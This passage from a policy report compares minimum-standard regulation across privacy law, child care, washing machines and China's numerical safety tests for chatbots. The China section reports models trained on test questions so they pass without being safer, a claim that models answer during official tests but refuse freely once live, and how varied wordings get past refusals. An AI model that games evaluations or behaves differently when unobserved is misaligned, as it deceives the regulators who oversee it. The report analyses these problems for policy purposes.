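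Fallah and colleagues suggest gentler rules for high-cost platforms, which they describe as typically small. In AI, however, size is a poor guide to which platforms need to sell data. Each answer from a free chatbot costs money to compute, so a huge developer might depend on data sales or advertising while a small one with paying subscribers did not. A size threshold like those in European and US state rules for the largest AI developers could therefore ban data sales by a large developer that depends on them while allowing them for a small one that doesn't.

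### Why consent can favour large firms

Privacy laws often let a firm use personal data if the user agrees. Campbell, Goldfarb and Tucker argue in *Privacy Regulation and Market Structure* (2011) that this condition favours large firms, because agreeing takes about the same effort whether a service meets many of a user's needs or only one.

Suppose a general news site covers all of a reader's interests at a quality of 10. A specialist site wants to enter the market at a quality of 12, but it covers only a fifth of those interests, so it adds 0.4 to what the reader gets. Reading and accepting a consent request takes away 0.5. Advertisers would pay 100 to reach the reader across all topics if sites could use personal data, and 50 if they couldn't. Entering costs the specialist 15.

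Without a consent rule, the specialist earns 20 from its fifth of the reader's interests, so it enters. With the rule, the reader won't agree to share data with the specialist, because the burden of agreeing is 0.5 and the benefit is only 0.4. The specialist would earn only 10 without the data, so it stays out. The general site keeps its reader because its benefit far exceeds the burden of agreeing, and its income rises from 80 to 100. The reader's benefit falls from 10.4 to 9.5.

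A specialist that charged a subscription might keep the reader by lowering its price to offset the trouble of consenting. A free site has no price to lower, so Campbell and colleagues expect the harm to competition to be greatest where services are free. They also find that the established firm never invests more in quality under the rule than without it, because it faces less of a threat from newcomers.

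If a standard consent form reduced the burden of agreeing from 0.5 to 0.3, the specialist would enter and use the data. Letting people agree once for all sites would also remove the disadvantage, but it would stop them from treating trusted and untrusted sites differently.

Campbell and colleagues assume that readers don't care how firms use their data, so the rule cannot benefit them in the model. They show how requiring consent can shut out a small competitor, but not whether the added privacy is worth that loss.

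### What happened to apps

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, took effect on 25 May 2018. It sets a privacy floor, a minimum that firms may exceed. The law gives people rights to see, correct, delete and move their data, and requires firms to build protection into their products. Fines can reach 4 percent of annual revenue or 20 million euros, whichever is larger.

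Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store every quarter from July 2016 to October 2019. About 100,000 apps had been disappearing each quarter, but 600,000 disappeared in the quarter when the law took effect. Over the surrounding year, 1.4 million disappeared, about 1.1 million more than usual.

Janßen and colleagues estimate that the entry of new apps also fell, by 47 percent, after the law took effect. They couldn't observe every app as soon as it appeared, so they compared groups of apps launched in different quarters when each group had reached the same age.

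Losing existing apps probably did users little harm, because those that left around that time had only about 3 percent of total use. The missing new apps may matter more, because the number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations fell by 44 percent and the number that reached 100,000 fell by 40 percent. Janßen and colleagues conclude that developers find it hard to predict which apps will succeed, so the law prevented apps that people would have used as well as ones that would have failed.

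They then estimated how easily one app can replace another, and calculated that the fall in entry would eventually cut consumer surplus by 32 percent. The calculation assumes that the missing apps are a random selection. But entry fell less among successful apps, which suggests that developers could partly predict which apps would succeed. If so, the loss would be smaller than 32 percent.

The study's main weakness is that it has no comparison group. The GDPR covers any firm that handles EU residents' data, wherever it is based, so few apps were clearly unaffected. In the year after the law took effect, 42 percent of apps by EU developers disappeared, compared with 38 to 50 percent in six countries outside the EU.

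Kollnig and Binns (2022) think that Google caused much of the fall. In December 2017, Google announced that it would remove outdated apps, its first clean-up on that scale in the store's ten years. The number of apps dropped by 116,654 in one day in March 2018, almost two months before the law took effect. Apple had always removed old apps, and its store saw no similar collapse. Downloads from Google's store rose by about 16 percent over the year.

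Janßen and colleagues point out that 30 percent of apps asking for sensitive data disappeared within a quarter, compared with 16 percent of other apps. But Google was also removing apps that used sensitive data without a privacy policy, so this pattern fits either explanation. The similar exit rates inside and outside the EU also fit a worldwide clean-up.

The evidence on new apps is stronger, because entry fell by about half in Apple's store too, where Google's policies didn't apply. Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German app developers in 2019. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The law probably discouraged some apps, but neither the survey nor the comparison with Apple shows that it caused the whole 47 percent fall.

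### Web suppliers and firms' use of data

Websites buy tools for advertising, measuring visits and other tasks from outside suppliers. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the suppliers used by more than 27,000 leading websites. In the week after the GDPR took effect, websites used 15 percent fewer suppliers for EU visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so a measure of market concentration rose by 17 percent. Suppliers owned by Google and Facebook gained share.

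This agrees with Campbell and colleagues' prediction that privacy rules favour large firms, but the cause seems to differ. Johnson and colleagues did not find that websites' consent requests explained the rise in concentration. Websites may have thought a well-known supplier was less likely to get them into legal trouble.

Most of the change had also faded by the end of 2018, when total supplier use and concentration were back to roughly their earlier levels. The effect lasted among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely. A study of only the first few weeks would have greatly overstated the law's lasting effect on the whole market.

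Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, had a better comparison group because they compared EU firms with similar US firms, using seven years of records from a large cloud-computing company. After the GDPR, the EU firms stored 26 percent less data and did 15 percent less processing than the comparison suggests they would have without the law. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the law had the same effect as a 20 percent rise in the cost of data.

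Firms' total costs rose by less than 20 percent, because data are only one of the things they pay for. The burden varied widely between firms and industries. Storing less data may be a benefit, since a thief can't steal records that a firm no longer keeps, but it appears only as a loss in an account of production costs.

### What the privacy was worth

None of these studies estimates the value of the privacy people gained. Janßen and colleagues say policymakers should weigh the estimated losses against the law's other aims. If their 32 percent figure is right, app users as a group benefited overall only if the added privacy was worth more than about a third of the value they had been getting from apps.

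Their evidence suggests that privacy improved modestly. About half of the apps launched before the law asked for at least one sensitive permission, such as access to location or contacts, compared with about 44 percent of those launched afterwards. Part of this decline continued an earlier trend, and after allowing for it, they link a fall of 2.3 percentage points to the law.

But permissions are a crude measure. An app can ask for someone's location and delete it within a minute, or keep it for years and sell it. The number of permissions also doesn't measure better security, the right to have data deleted, or benefits to other people, such as the friends whose phone numbers an app no longer copies from a user's contacts.

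The law's cost to firms is also uncertain. Janßen and colleagues cite two studies in which fewer customers let firms use their data, but those who still did became more valuable, which made up for the smaller number. A firm that loses a tenth of its data may therefore lose less than a tenth of its income.

### Privacy terms among AI chatbots

AI developers can use conversations to improve their models and to sell advertising. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six appeared to train on consumers' conversations by default. Business customers often get stronger protection. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, do not train on business customers' data unless the customers agree.

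In August 2025, Anthropic began offering consumers less privacy than before. It asked people on Claude's free and personal paid plans whether it could train on their conversations, with the permission switched on by default. It would keep conversations for up to five years if the user accepted and for 30 days otherwise. Competition did not prevent Anthropic from changing its earlier terms, perhaps because the data had become too valuable for improving its models.

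Other firms have made privacy a selling point. In July 2025, the Swiss email company Proton launched Lumo, a chatbot that keeps no logs of conversations and encrypts saved ones so that Proton cannot read them. In early 2026, OpenAI began testing adverts in the free and cheapest paid versions of ChatGPT in the United States, and promised not to sell users' data to advertisers. Anthropic responded by promising, in a Super Bowl commercial, to keep adverts out of Claude.

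This looks like the market that Casadesus-Masanell and Hervas-Drane describe, in which one firm relies on advertising and another on prices. But the developer of a chatbot without adverts can still train on conversations, so customers who choose it for privacy may get less than they expect. The commercials and new terms show what developers think customers want, but not how many people switch chatbots for privacy or what they would pay for it.

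Meta's terms suggest that the law can matter more than competition. In October 2025, Meta announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose adverts, but not at first in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea, which all have strict privacy laws. Competition had not pushed Meta to offer the same protection to users elsewhere.

A privacy floor could require developers to get explicit permission before they train on users' conversations. If a tenth of users agreed, a developer with 500 million users could still train on conversations from 50 million people, while a newcomer with a million users would have conversations from 100,000. Both would lose the same share of their data, but the newcomer might have too little left to improve its model.

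## Measured effects of floors in child care and household appliances

The effects of minimum standards for child care and household appliances in the United States are easier to study than those of Europe's data protection law, which took effect across the EU on a single day and left researchers with few unaffected firms for comparison. Each state sets its own minimum rules for child care, and federal efficiency standards for appliances become stricter at different times for different products. In Ronnen's model, a mild floor improves products and makes them cheaper for their quality, while a strict one drives a seller out of the market. Under these standards, appliance makers mostly improved their machines without raising prices, but some child care centres appear to have closed.

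### Staffing rules in child care

State child care rules cover health and safety, staff qualifications and the number of children per caregiver. Every state but one limits that number for three-year-olds, with limits ranging from 7 to 15 (Herbst 2022, *Child Care in the United States*).

A staffing limit creates a per-use cost. Suppose a caregiver costs $40,000 a year. If the limit falls from four infants per caregiver to three, staff costs rise from $10,000 to about $13,300 per infant. The increase per infant is no smaller at a large centre than at a small one, because each extra child needs more staff time.

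The best-known study of these rules, published by Hotz and Xiao in 2011, uses records of individual centres from 1987, 1992 and 1997. It compares each centre and state with itself over time, and allows for nationwide changes. Comparing strict states with lenient ones would be misleading, because a rich state might have both stricter rules and more centres. Only nine states changed their staffing limits in those ten years, so the results depend on a few cases.

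Stricter staffing rules reduced the number of child care centres, especially in poorer areas, and the remaining centres did not add places to compensate. A larger share of centres earned national accreditation, particularly in richer areas, so the gains and losses fell largely on different families. Accreditation measures quality only indirectly, and the accredited share in an area can rise simply because unaccredited centres close.

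Chipty and Witte (1997), in *An Empirical Investigation of Firms' Responses to Minimum Standards Regulations*, looked at quality more directly, using a national survey of child care centres. They found that floors made centres more likely to leave some markets. In markets that no centre left, a floor could raise both the average and the highest quality. They suggest that the better centres improved to stay ahead of their rivals, as the leader does in Ronnen's model.

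Chipty and Witte found that very strict floors could drive out high-quality centres, lowering both the average and the highest quality. This is closer to Lutz's example, in which the former leader leaves the market, than to Ronnen's, in which the weaker seller leaves. A centre might be excellent because of its experienced teachers and still be unable to afford more of them. Chipty and Witte compared different states at one time, so unmeasured differences between the states may explain part of their result.

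### A retest with newer data

Lee, Sojourner and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Child Care Regulations on Child Care Markets*, repeated Hotz and Xiao's analysis as closely as public data allowed, using 2,168 counties in 2011, 2014 and 2017. They estimate that tightening the limit from about 13 children per caregiver to 10 would reduce the number of centres by 3 percent. The estimate is not statistically significant, and its margin of error runs from a fall of about 27 percent to a rise of about 20 percent, so a large loss of centres remains possible. Only seven states and the District of Columbia changed their staffing rules in those years, none by more than about 12 percent.

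The one significant decline was among centres with 20 to 49 employees. The estimate implies that about two thirds of them would disappear, which is hard to believe. The estimate that uses data for every year implies a fall of about 2 percent.

Lee and colleagues got a more precise answer by comparing centres within ten miles of state borders. If strict rules drove centres away, more of them would locate just across the border in the more lenient state. The study found no such pattern. The number of centres per family was less than 1 percent lower on the stricter side, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way. This makes a large effect less likely, although the comparison doesn't account for how much the rules differ at each border.

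The results for poor areas also conflict. In the county data, the decline in larger centres was mostly in poorer counties. At the borders, Lee and colleagues report more child care jobs on the stricter side in the poorest third of areas. The size of that estimate suggests that two column headings are swapped and that the result is about the number of centres, not jobs. The result also disappears when the estimates aren't adjusted for the local population. Hotz and Xiao's finding that poor areas lose the most centres is plausible, but the newer data don't confirm it.

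### Centres that exceed, break or work around the rules

Staffing rules may have had small effects partly because most centres already did better than the law required. Herbst describes a study by Blau of about 100 centres in each of four states in 1993. Between 70 and 80 percent of classrooms exceeded the requirements for staffing and group size. The rules put pressure on only the other 20 to 30 percent, and many of those broke them (11 to 20 percent of all classrooms).

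An average violation rate can therefore make enforcement look more effective than it is. If 80 of 100 classrooms would meet a rule anyway and 10 break it, 90 percent comply, but the rule has failed in half of the 20 classrooms where it could have made a difference.

Later studies also found frequent violations. In 2020, a third of online advertisements for lead teachers listed education requirements below the state minimum, although some of those centres may still have hired qualified people. During unannounced inspections in North Carolina, officials found at least one severe violation at 32 percent of centres.

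Centres can also obey one rule and save money elsewhere. Blau found that when states required better-educated and more experienced teachers, centres assigned more children to each member of staff. Ali and colleagues also found the reverse substitution, in which stricter limits on group sizes and staffing reduced demand for teachers with bachelor's degrees and made job advertisements more likely to violate the education rules. A floor on a single measure of AI safety could likewise lead developers to cut back on other aspects of safety.

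The evidence on whether tougher child care regulation improves quality is mixed. Blau found that tougher staffing rules did not improve ratings of classroom quality, but Currie and Hotz (2004) found that tougher regulation reduced serious accidents in centres. Accidents are closer than classroom ratings to what a safety floor is meant to address. A full count of accidents would include those among children whose parents moved them to cheaper home care, much of which is unregulated. Studies disagree on how many parents do this.

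Herbst concludes that the rules don't appear to affect prices. *Regulation and the Cost of Child Care*, from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, links allowing one more infant per caregiver to costs 9 to 20 percent lower. A centre that went from four infants per caregiver to five would save 20 percent only if caregivers' pay were its entire cost. If centres respond to staffing rules by hiring less qualified people, prices could stay the same while the quality of care falls.

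### Efficiency standards for washing machines

The US Department of Energy sets efficiency floors for household appliances, and the voluntary Energy Star label identifies the most efficient models. For washing machines, both standards became stricter on 1 January 2004 and again on 1 January 2007. The floor for standard machines was 1.04 cubic feet of drum space per kilowatt-hour from 2004 and 1.26 from 2007. Including the energy to dry the clothes, a machine with a three-cubic-foot drum could use up to about 2.9 kilowatt-hours per load from 2004 and 2.4 from 2007.

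Spurlock (2013), in *Appliance Efficiency Standards and Price Discrimination*, used shops' sales records to study what happened when standards changed in 2004 and 2007. Prices dropped at once and then fell faster than before. The largest immediate drop was among fairly inefficient models that still met the new standard. Manufacturers also introduced more models at the most efficient end of the market. In 2004, they modified many existing machines and put them back on sale, which suggests that some improvements were cheap. They did this with fewer machines in 2007.

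Spurlock (2014) found in *The Implications of Market Structure for Appliance Energy Efficiency Regulation* that the price of a given model also fell on average when each standard took effect, so the price drop did not come only from makers replacing expensive machines with cheaper ones. Spurlock, Yang and Dale (2013) used clothes dryers as a comparison group and found that the standards lowered washer prices overall.

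Houde and Spurlock (2015), in *Do Energy Efficiency Standards Improve Quality?*, studied washers, dishwashers, freezers, room air conditioners and two kinds of refrigerator from 2001 to 2011. They inferred quality from sales, reasoning that if two machines cost the same and one sells better, buyers must value it more. When a standard changed, they compared the models that left the market with those that replaced them.

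Most of the stricter standards raised quality. Prices sometimes fell, but most price changes were too small to distinguish from chance. Quality also rose in ways unrelated to energy, so makers did not generally make machines more efficient by making them worse in other ways. Washers are a partial exception, because their quality declined over the decade once Houde and Spurlock allowed for energy use and drum size, even though makers kept adding features.

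The standard allows a washer with a larger drum to use more energy. After 2007, a washer with a 3.5-cubic-foot drum could use about 2.8 kilowatt-hours per load, almost as much as the 3-cubic-foot machine was allowed before. Buyers valued the extra space, but a household that washed the same clothes in a bigger drum would save less energy than the improved score implied.

### Why washer prices fell

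Ronnen's model predicts both the falling prices and the better machines, because a floor narrows the gap between products and so increases competition. Spurlock's evidence fits this pattern, since prices fell most for machines just above those the floor removed.

But a single company that sells a range of machines can produce the same pattern without competitors. Suppose it sells a basic washer with an efficiency of 2 and a better one with an efficiency of 4. Some buyers value each unit of efficiency at 3, and a second group values it at 5. The company charges 6 for the basic washer. The second group would gain 4 from buying it (10 − 6), so the better washer, which is worth 20 to them, can cost at most 16. If a floor raises the basic washer's efficiency to 3, its price rises to 9, but the second group would now gain 6 from buying it (15 − 9). The company has to cut the better washer's price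 to 14 to keep them from switching.

Spurlock favours this explanation, known as price discrimination. It is plausible because Whirlpool and its brands had almost 60 percent of the washer market. Changes to the Energy Star label on the same dates complicate the test, since a model that lost its label might have become cheaper for that reason. However, prices fell most for less efficient models that already lacked the label.

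Mass production could also explain the price drop. Chen, Dale and Roberts assumed that prices fell in 2007 because making more of each model lowered its cost. Spurlock argues that under perfect competition the less efficient models should have become more expensive. But these models probably gained many of the customers who would have bought the banned machines, so makers could have produced more of them at a lower cost per machine.

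Brucal and Roberts (2019), in *Do Energy Efficiency Standards Hurt Consumers?*, built price indices from changes in each model's price and from how buyers moved between old and new models. They also found that prices fell while quality rose, especially when standards became stricter. They attribute much of the fall to innovation, or to makers' new models taking sales from their own older ones, and find little or no effect on competition between makers. An earlier version of the paper found that new dryers also undercut their makers' older models, although the dryer standard had not changed at the time. Some of the fall in washer prices may therefore be unrelated to the floor.

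The evidence that buyers did not lose is stronger than the evidence for any one explanation of why. Different methods gave similar results, but the Department of Energy, which sets the standards, funded Spurlock's work and that of Houde and Spurlock, and its laboratory in Berkeley supported Brucal and Roberts. Although the average buyer gained, poorer buyers could have lost if the cheapest machines disappeared. *Equity implications of market structure and appliance energy efficiency regulation* (2022) notes that the effect on these buyers depends on how suppliers set their prices.

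The standards were also relatively mild. The department may adopt one only if it is technically feasible and economically justified, and must not adopt one that it knows would reduce the availability or performance of products. Manufacturers had three years to prepare for the 2004 floor and six for the 2007 floor. These studies therefore show what can happen when a floor is well below the exit threshold, but provide little evidence about floors close to it.

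### How closely frontier AI resembles either market

The two markets differ in several ways that could explain their different results, and frontier AI shares some features with each.

| | Child care | Washing machines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers | About 129,000 centres | Four main makers | A few developers |
| Size of market | Local | National | Worldwide |
| Main cost of meeting a floor | Staff for each child | Redesign, and better parts in each machine | Research, training and testing, and some cost per query |
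| What buyers can see | Little of the daily care | Efficiency label, size and features | Capability, but not resistance to misuse |
| What an inspector must check | Each classroom, repeatedly | Each model | Each model, and again after updates |
| Harm to people other than the buyer | Accidents to children | Pollution from energy use | Fraud, cyberattacks and possibly catastrophes |

Frontier AI is much closer to washing machines than to child care in its sellers and costs. A developer can spread the cost of a safer model across customers worldwide, as Whirlpool could spread the cost of a new design across the country. A child care centre in a poor town can draw only on nearby families, and it closes if they can't pay for more staff. The appliance evidence is therefore a reason to doubt that a mild floor on developers would raise prices much.

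Adapters may be closer to child care centres. A rule requiring them to have a person review a certain share of their AI products' answers would work much like a staffing limit. Its cost would grow with use, and some adapters might leave markets where customers pay little. Others might assign less qualified reviewers. Inspectors would have to visit many small companies to check for this, whereas one test of a developer's model covers every copy.

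AI safety is closer to child care than to household appliances in how much buyers can see. Herbst reports that parents' satisfaction with a child care centre is unrelated to its measured quality. Washing machine makers, by contrast, could combine the required efficiency with bigger drums, which shoppers noticed and valued. Protection against misuse has no such appeal to customers, so a safety floor gives an AI developer less reason to go beyond the minimum.

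Parents who can't afford a regulated centre can turn to unregulated home care, and some AI users could similarly switch to a downloadable model whose developer ignores the law. By contrast, few people can avoid a washing machine standard that applies to every machine made for sale in the country.

AI also changes much faster than either market. The Department of Energy usually takes three to five years to adopt a standard, and manufacturers then get about three more to comply. AI developers release several generations of models in that time. Even for washers, the department had to change its efficiency measure in 2004 to include the energy used for drying. An AI regulator would have to revise its tests far more often, and developers would have less time to find cheap ways to meet them.

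Rapid change would also make an AI floor harder to evaluate. If models were already becoming cheaper and safer, comparing them before and after the floor would make both trends look like effects of the law. Researchers addressed this problem for washers by comparing them with dryers. For AI, they could compare a risk that the floor covers with one that it doesn't, provided developers hadn't shifted effort between the two.

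Neither market provides evidence about catastrophic harm. A wasteful washer adds a little pollution with each load, and an accident in a child care centre harms the children there. A floor can reduce total harm in such markets even if inspectors tolerate some violations. If one AI model could help someone cause a disaster, a floor that 90 percent of developers obeyed might do very little to reduce the danger.

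## China's numerical safety tests for generative AI

China has set a numerical safety floor for AI chatbots open to the public. A chatbot should give acceptable answers to at least 90 percent of a set of test questions and refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it ought to refuse. It should also refuse no more than 5 percent of the questions it ought to answer, which limits excessive caution.

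### The rules in force

The legal basis for the tests is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which seven government bodies issued in July 2023. According to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by the pseudonymous analyst Bit Wise, the measures require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for any service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers ordinary chatbots and image generators.

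The measures are binding but contain no pass marks. The pass marks come from *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024), a technical document from the national standards committee TC260. The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, kept the pass marks and took effect on 1 November 2025. This standard is only recommended, but Bit Wise, in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, expected an earlier draft to matter in practice because companies submit their test questions with their filings.

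The Cyberspace Administration of China still processes filings under the 2023 measures, according to its latest notice of completed filings, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Xinhua's *事关互联网信息服务 国家网信办再次公开征求意见* (2026) describes a July draft that would add a section on AI to China's general rules for internet services. Separate rules for AI services that imitate human companions took effect in July, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a digest by the law firm Merits & Tree.

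Officials also test a model with questions themselves before its release, so meeting the standard doesn't guarantee approval. Scholars have disagreed about whether this makes the filing a licence or a simple registration. Chinese lawyers told Bit Wise in 2024 that a company may have to retrain its model several times until officials are satisfied, which amounts to a licence.

### The test step by step

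The test begins with the training data. Before collecting data from a website or other source, the developer checks a sample, and must not use the source if more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". The developer repeats the check after collection and then filters all the data. At least 96 percent of 4,000 items checked by hand must be acceptable, and at least 98 percent of the items must be acceptable in an automated check of a tenth of the data.

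The developer then writes three banks of questions and tests the model on a random sample from each.

| Test | Minimum size of bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions to refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions to answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

With samples of the minimum size, a model can pass despite giving 100 unacceptable answers, answering 15 forbidden questions and refusing 15 permitted ones.

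The 90 percent mark is in the main text of the 2025 standard, but both refusal rates appear only in an appendix of reference methods. The main text is stricter, requiring a model to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously seek illegal content, and to answer all others.

Officials often expect more than the published minimum. Bit Wise reports that NetEase, a technology company that helps developers comply, recommends a bank of 5,000 to 10,000 questions and a refusal rate of at least 97 percent. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*, reported in 2024 that companies had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions.

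The standard also sets a privacy floor. Developers need consent or another legal ground to train on people's personal information. Users must have an easy way to stop a developer from training on what they type, such as a setting no more than four clicks from the main screen.

### Why the cap on refusals is partly a fixed level

Without the cap, a developer could pass by refusing anything that looked risky. Suppose a filter gives each question a risk score and refuses every question above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more forbidden questions but also more permitted ones. The table compares an ordinary filter with one that is better at distinguishing forbidden questions from permitted ones.

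| Setting | Ordinary filter: forbidden refused | Ordinary filter: permitted refused | Better filter: forbidden refused | Better filter: permitted refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 90% | 2% | 98% | 2% |
| Medium | 95% | 5% | 99% | 5% |
| Strict | 98% | 12% | 99.7% | 12% |

The ordinary filter passes only at the medium setting. The rule therefore sets a fixed level for that filter's developer, who cannot make the model more or less cautious. The better filter passes at both the medium and lenient settings, and at the lenient setting it exceeds the 95 percent floor by three points. Neither filter passes at the strict setting. The cap therefore lets developers exceed the floor by making filters more accurate, but not by making models refuse more.

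This rules out some products that customers might want, such as a general chatbot for schools that avoids all discussion of violence. But developers of a model built for one field can leave irrelevant topics out of the bank of permitted questions, and the model should then refuse questions about them.

Customers already dislike needless refusals, but the permitted questions must cover China's political system, national image, history and "heroic martyrs", subjects on which a developer may fear officials more than losing customers. Without a cap on refusals, the developer's safest choice would be a model that refuses to discuss them. The cap makes the model answer, and the answers must be politically acceptable.

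### What counts as safety

The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern "socialist core values" and include inciting subversion and promoting terrorism or pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven are harms to individuals, including invasion of privacy. The other two are serious inaccuracy and unhelpfulness in sensitive uses such as medicine.

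The question banks give these risks unequal weight. The main bank must have at least 50 questions on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks, but only 20 on each of the other 14. If a bank of 2,000 had 20 questions on each of nine risks, including privacy, a model could fail all 180, pass the rest and still score 91 percent. The bank of questions that a model should refuse must cover only the 17 political and discrimination risks.

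The economic case for safety floors also doesn't apply to political conformity, because not every buyer wants more of it. Many users would prefer a chatbot that discusses the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, so forcing all developers to censor the subject can make the product worse for them.

The tests largely omit catastrophic risks. The 2024 document had a passage telling developers to watch for AI that might deceive people, copy itself, or help with malware or with biological or chemical weapons, but no test for these dangers. The 2025 standard dropped the passage. A question about weapons could fall under terrorism or national security, but the standard doesn't require developers to measure how much a model could help an attacker. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* notes that weak results by leading Chinese companies on tests of such risks have drawn little official response.

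The rules may still reduce some ordinary harms. A December 2025 Wall Street Journal article, reproduced in Slashdot's *China Is Worried AI Threatens Party Rule*, reports that researchers outside China found that Chinese chatbots often produce less violence and pornography than American ones and are less likely to steer people toward self-harm. But the models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rules.

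### How many services have registered

A company that trains, fine-tunes or runs its own model needs a full filing, according to *What is China's AIGC Filing?* by the compliance firm AppInChina. A company whose app only calls a model that already has a filing can use a lighter local registration.

Tech.co's *Watch Out, ChatGPT* reported just over 40 approved models in early 2024, and Bit Wise gives 190 for August 2024. The later totals below come from the regulator's latest notice and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The additions for January to April 2026 come from two Digital Policy Alert notices, both titled *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*.

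| Date | Services with a full filing | Apps with a local registration |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Just over 40 | – |
| August 2024 | 190 | – |
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| End of April 2026 | 868 | 530 |
| End of October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

In the first ten months of 2026, 497 services completed a full filing, compared with 446 in all of 2025. The regulator publishes only successful filings, so outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate. In May 2024, only about 45 percent of 305 known Chinese models were registered, but 60 of the 305 came from research institutions that may never have intended to release them.

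### Costs and entry

A ChinaTalk writer posed as a student start-up and asked agencies what they would charge to prepare a filing. Quotes ranged from 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (roughly $2,000 to $11,000), and the start-up would still have to do the technical work. Review usually takes two to five months, and a failed application can stretch the process to a year.

The delay may cost more than the paperwork. If a start-up spends 200,000 yuan a month, a five-month wait costs it 1 million yuan, over twelve times the highest quote. A five-person company must meet the same requirements as Alibaba, so the burden is likely to be heavier for small developers. Some local governments subsidize companies that complete a filing, sometimes with millions of yuan, but many add other conditions.

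This evidence shows what small developers face, but not how many give up. MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026* reports 55,000 new generative AI companies in those six months. The rules haven't stopped people from founding AI companies, but more might have been founded without them. The lighter registration could also encourage small companies to build on somebody else's model instead of training their own. The number of registered apps has grown faster than the number of filed services in 2026, which is consistent with this, but cheap access to good models could also explain it.

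Large developers, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek, also helped to draft the standard. Leland's argument suggests that such companies would want a strict standard because it could keep out competitors. But Alibaba publicly asked for looser controls on training data in 2024, so at least that part of the rules does not look like its attempt to shut out rivals.

The effect on models offered only abroad is even less certain. The 2024 document covers services for the public in mainland China, so a developer could avoid the test by selling elsewhere. Bit Wise raises the possibility that some might launch overseas first while waiting for approval. Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025) reports that China blocks Western chatbots, so their absence doesn't show that they would fail the test. A foreign brand can complete a filing. In November 2026,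 Apple extended the filing for its AI service to tablets and laptops, according to a headline on the page of Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

### Training to the test

The standard suggests that developers use a bank of risky questions to improve a model and then test it again. It doesn't require them to keep these questions out of the test that determines whether the model passes. Suppose a model refuses 80 percent of forbidden questions. Its developer trains it on 400 of the 500 questions in the bank until it refuses all 400, but it still refuses only 80 percent of the other 100. It now refuses 480 of the 500, or 96 percent, and would probably pass, although it is no safer when users ask something new.

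Companies prepare for the test. TelecomLive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies* cites a Wall Street Journal report that agencies coach chatbots much as tutors prepare students for an exam. Practice can also teach a model to handle a whole subject, so this coaching doesn't prove that the models fail on new questions. Better evidence would come from comparing a model's scores on its developer's questions with its scores on similar ones it had never seen. No such comparison appears in the public record.

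Some evidence suggests that models behave differently after approval. A developer in Shanghai told the Financial Times that models have to answer during official tests but that nobody pays attention once they go live, according to Eulerpool's *China Tightens AI Supervision with Stricter Censorship Regulations*. The same report says that some large models refuse to answer almost any question about President Xi. If this is common, the cap on refusals holds models to a fixed level only during the test. The claim about lax enforcement comes from one anonymous source, and Bit Wise found signs that officials stay in contact with companies after launch.

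Keeping official test questions secret makes it harder to train a model only for the exam, but it also makes the rule less predictable. An employee in Hangzhou told the Financial Times that their company failed its first review without a clear explanation, asked other companies for advice and passed months later (quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*). A regulator could reduce this problem by explaining each failure and publishing the pass marks, the subjects and some sample questions, while keeping the real questions secret.

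The pass marks have not changed since February 2024, but developers are supposed to update the questions at least monthly. The test can therefore adapt to new risks much faster than the American appliance standards could. The strictness of the floor depends on the questions as well as the pass marks. A developer can raise its score by writing easier questions, without improving its model, so scores are comparable only if somebody independent chooses the questions.

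An average pass rate also protects poorly against rare but severe harm. If each attempt at a forbidden question has an independent 5 percent chance of getting an answer, someone who tries five wordings has a 23 percent chance of getting at least one. The 2024 document told developers to take measures such as suspending users after three improper questions in a row or five in a day, but the 2025 standard lets each company set its own threshold. To guard against a model giving out a dangerous weapon recipe, a regulator would need a separate limit and testers who try to defeat the safeguards.

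## European and US state rules for the largest developers

The main laws on large AI developers in the European Union, California and New York require developers to assess the risks of their models, publish plans for dealing with those risks and report serious incidents. They largely let each developer decide how safe a model has to be, and they don't set percentages for developers to reach, as China's standard does.

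### Who is covered, and what they must do

The EU's AI Act covers all general-purpose models, but its strictest duties apply only to those with "systemic risk". The law presumes a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the European Commission can designate other models.

California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. Most of their duties also apply only to developers that, together with affiliated companies, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. On chips that perform 400 trillion useful operations a second and rent for $2 an hour, 10²⁵ operations would cost about $14 million and 10²⁶ about $140 million.

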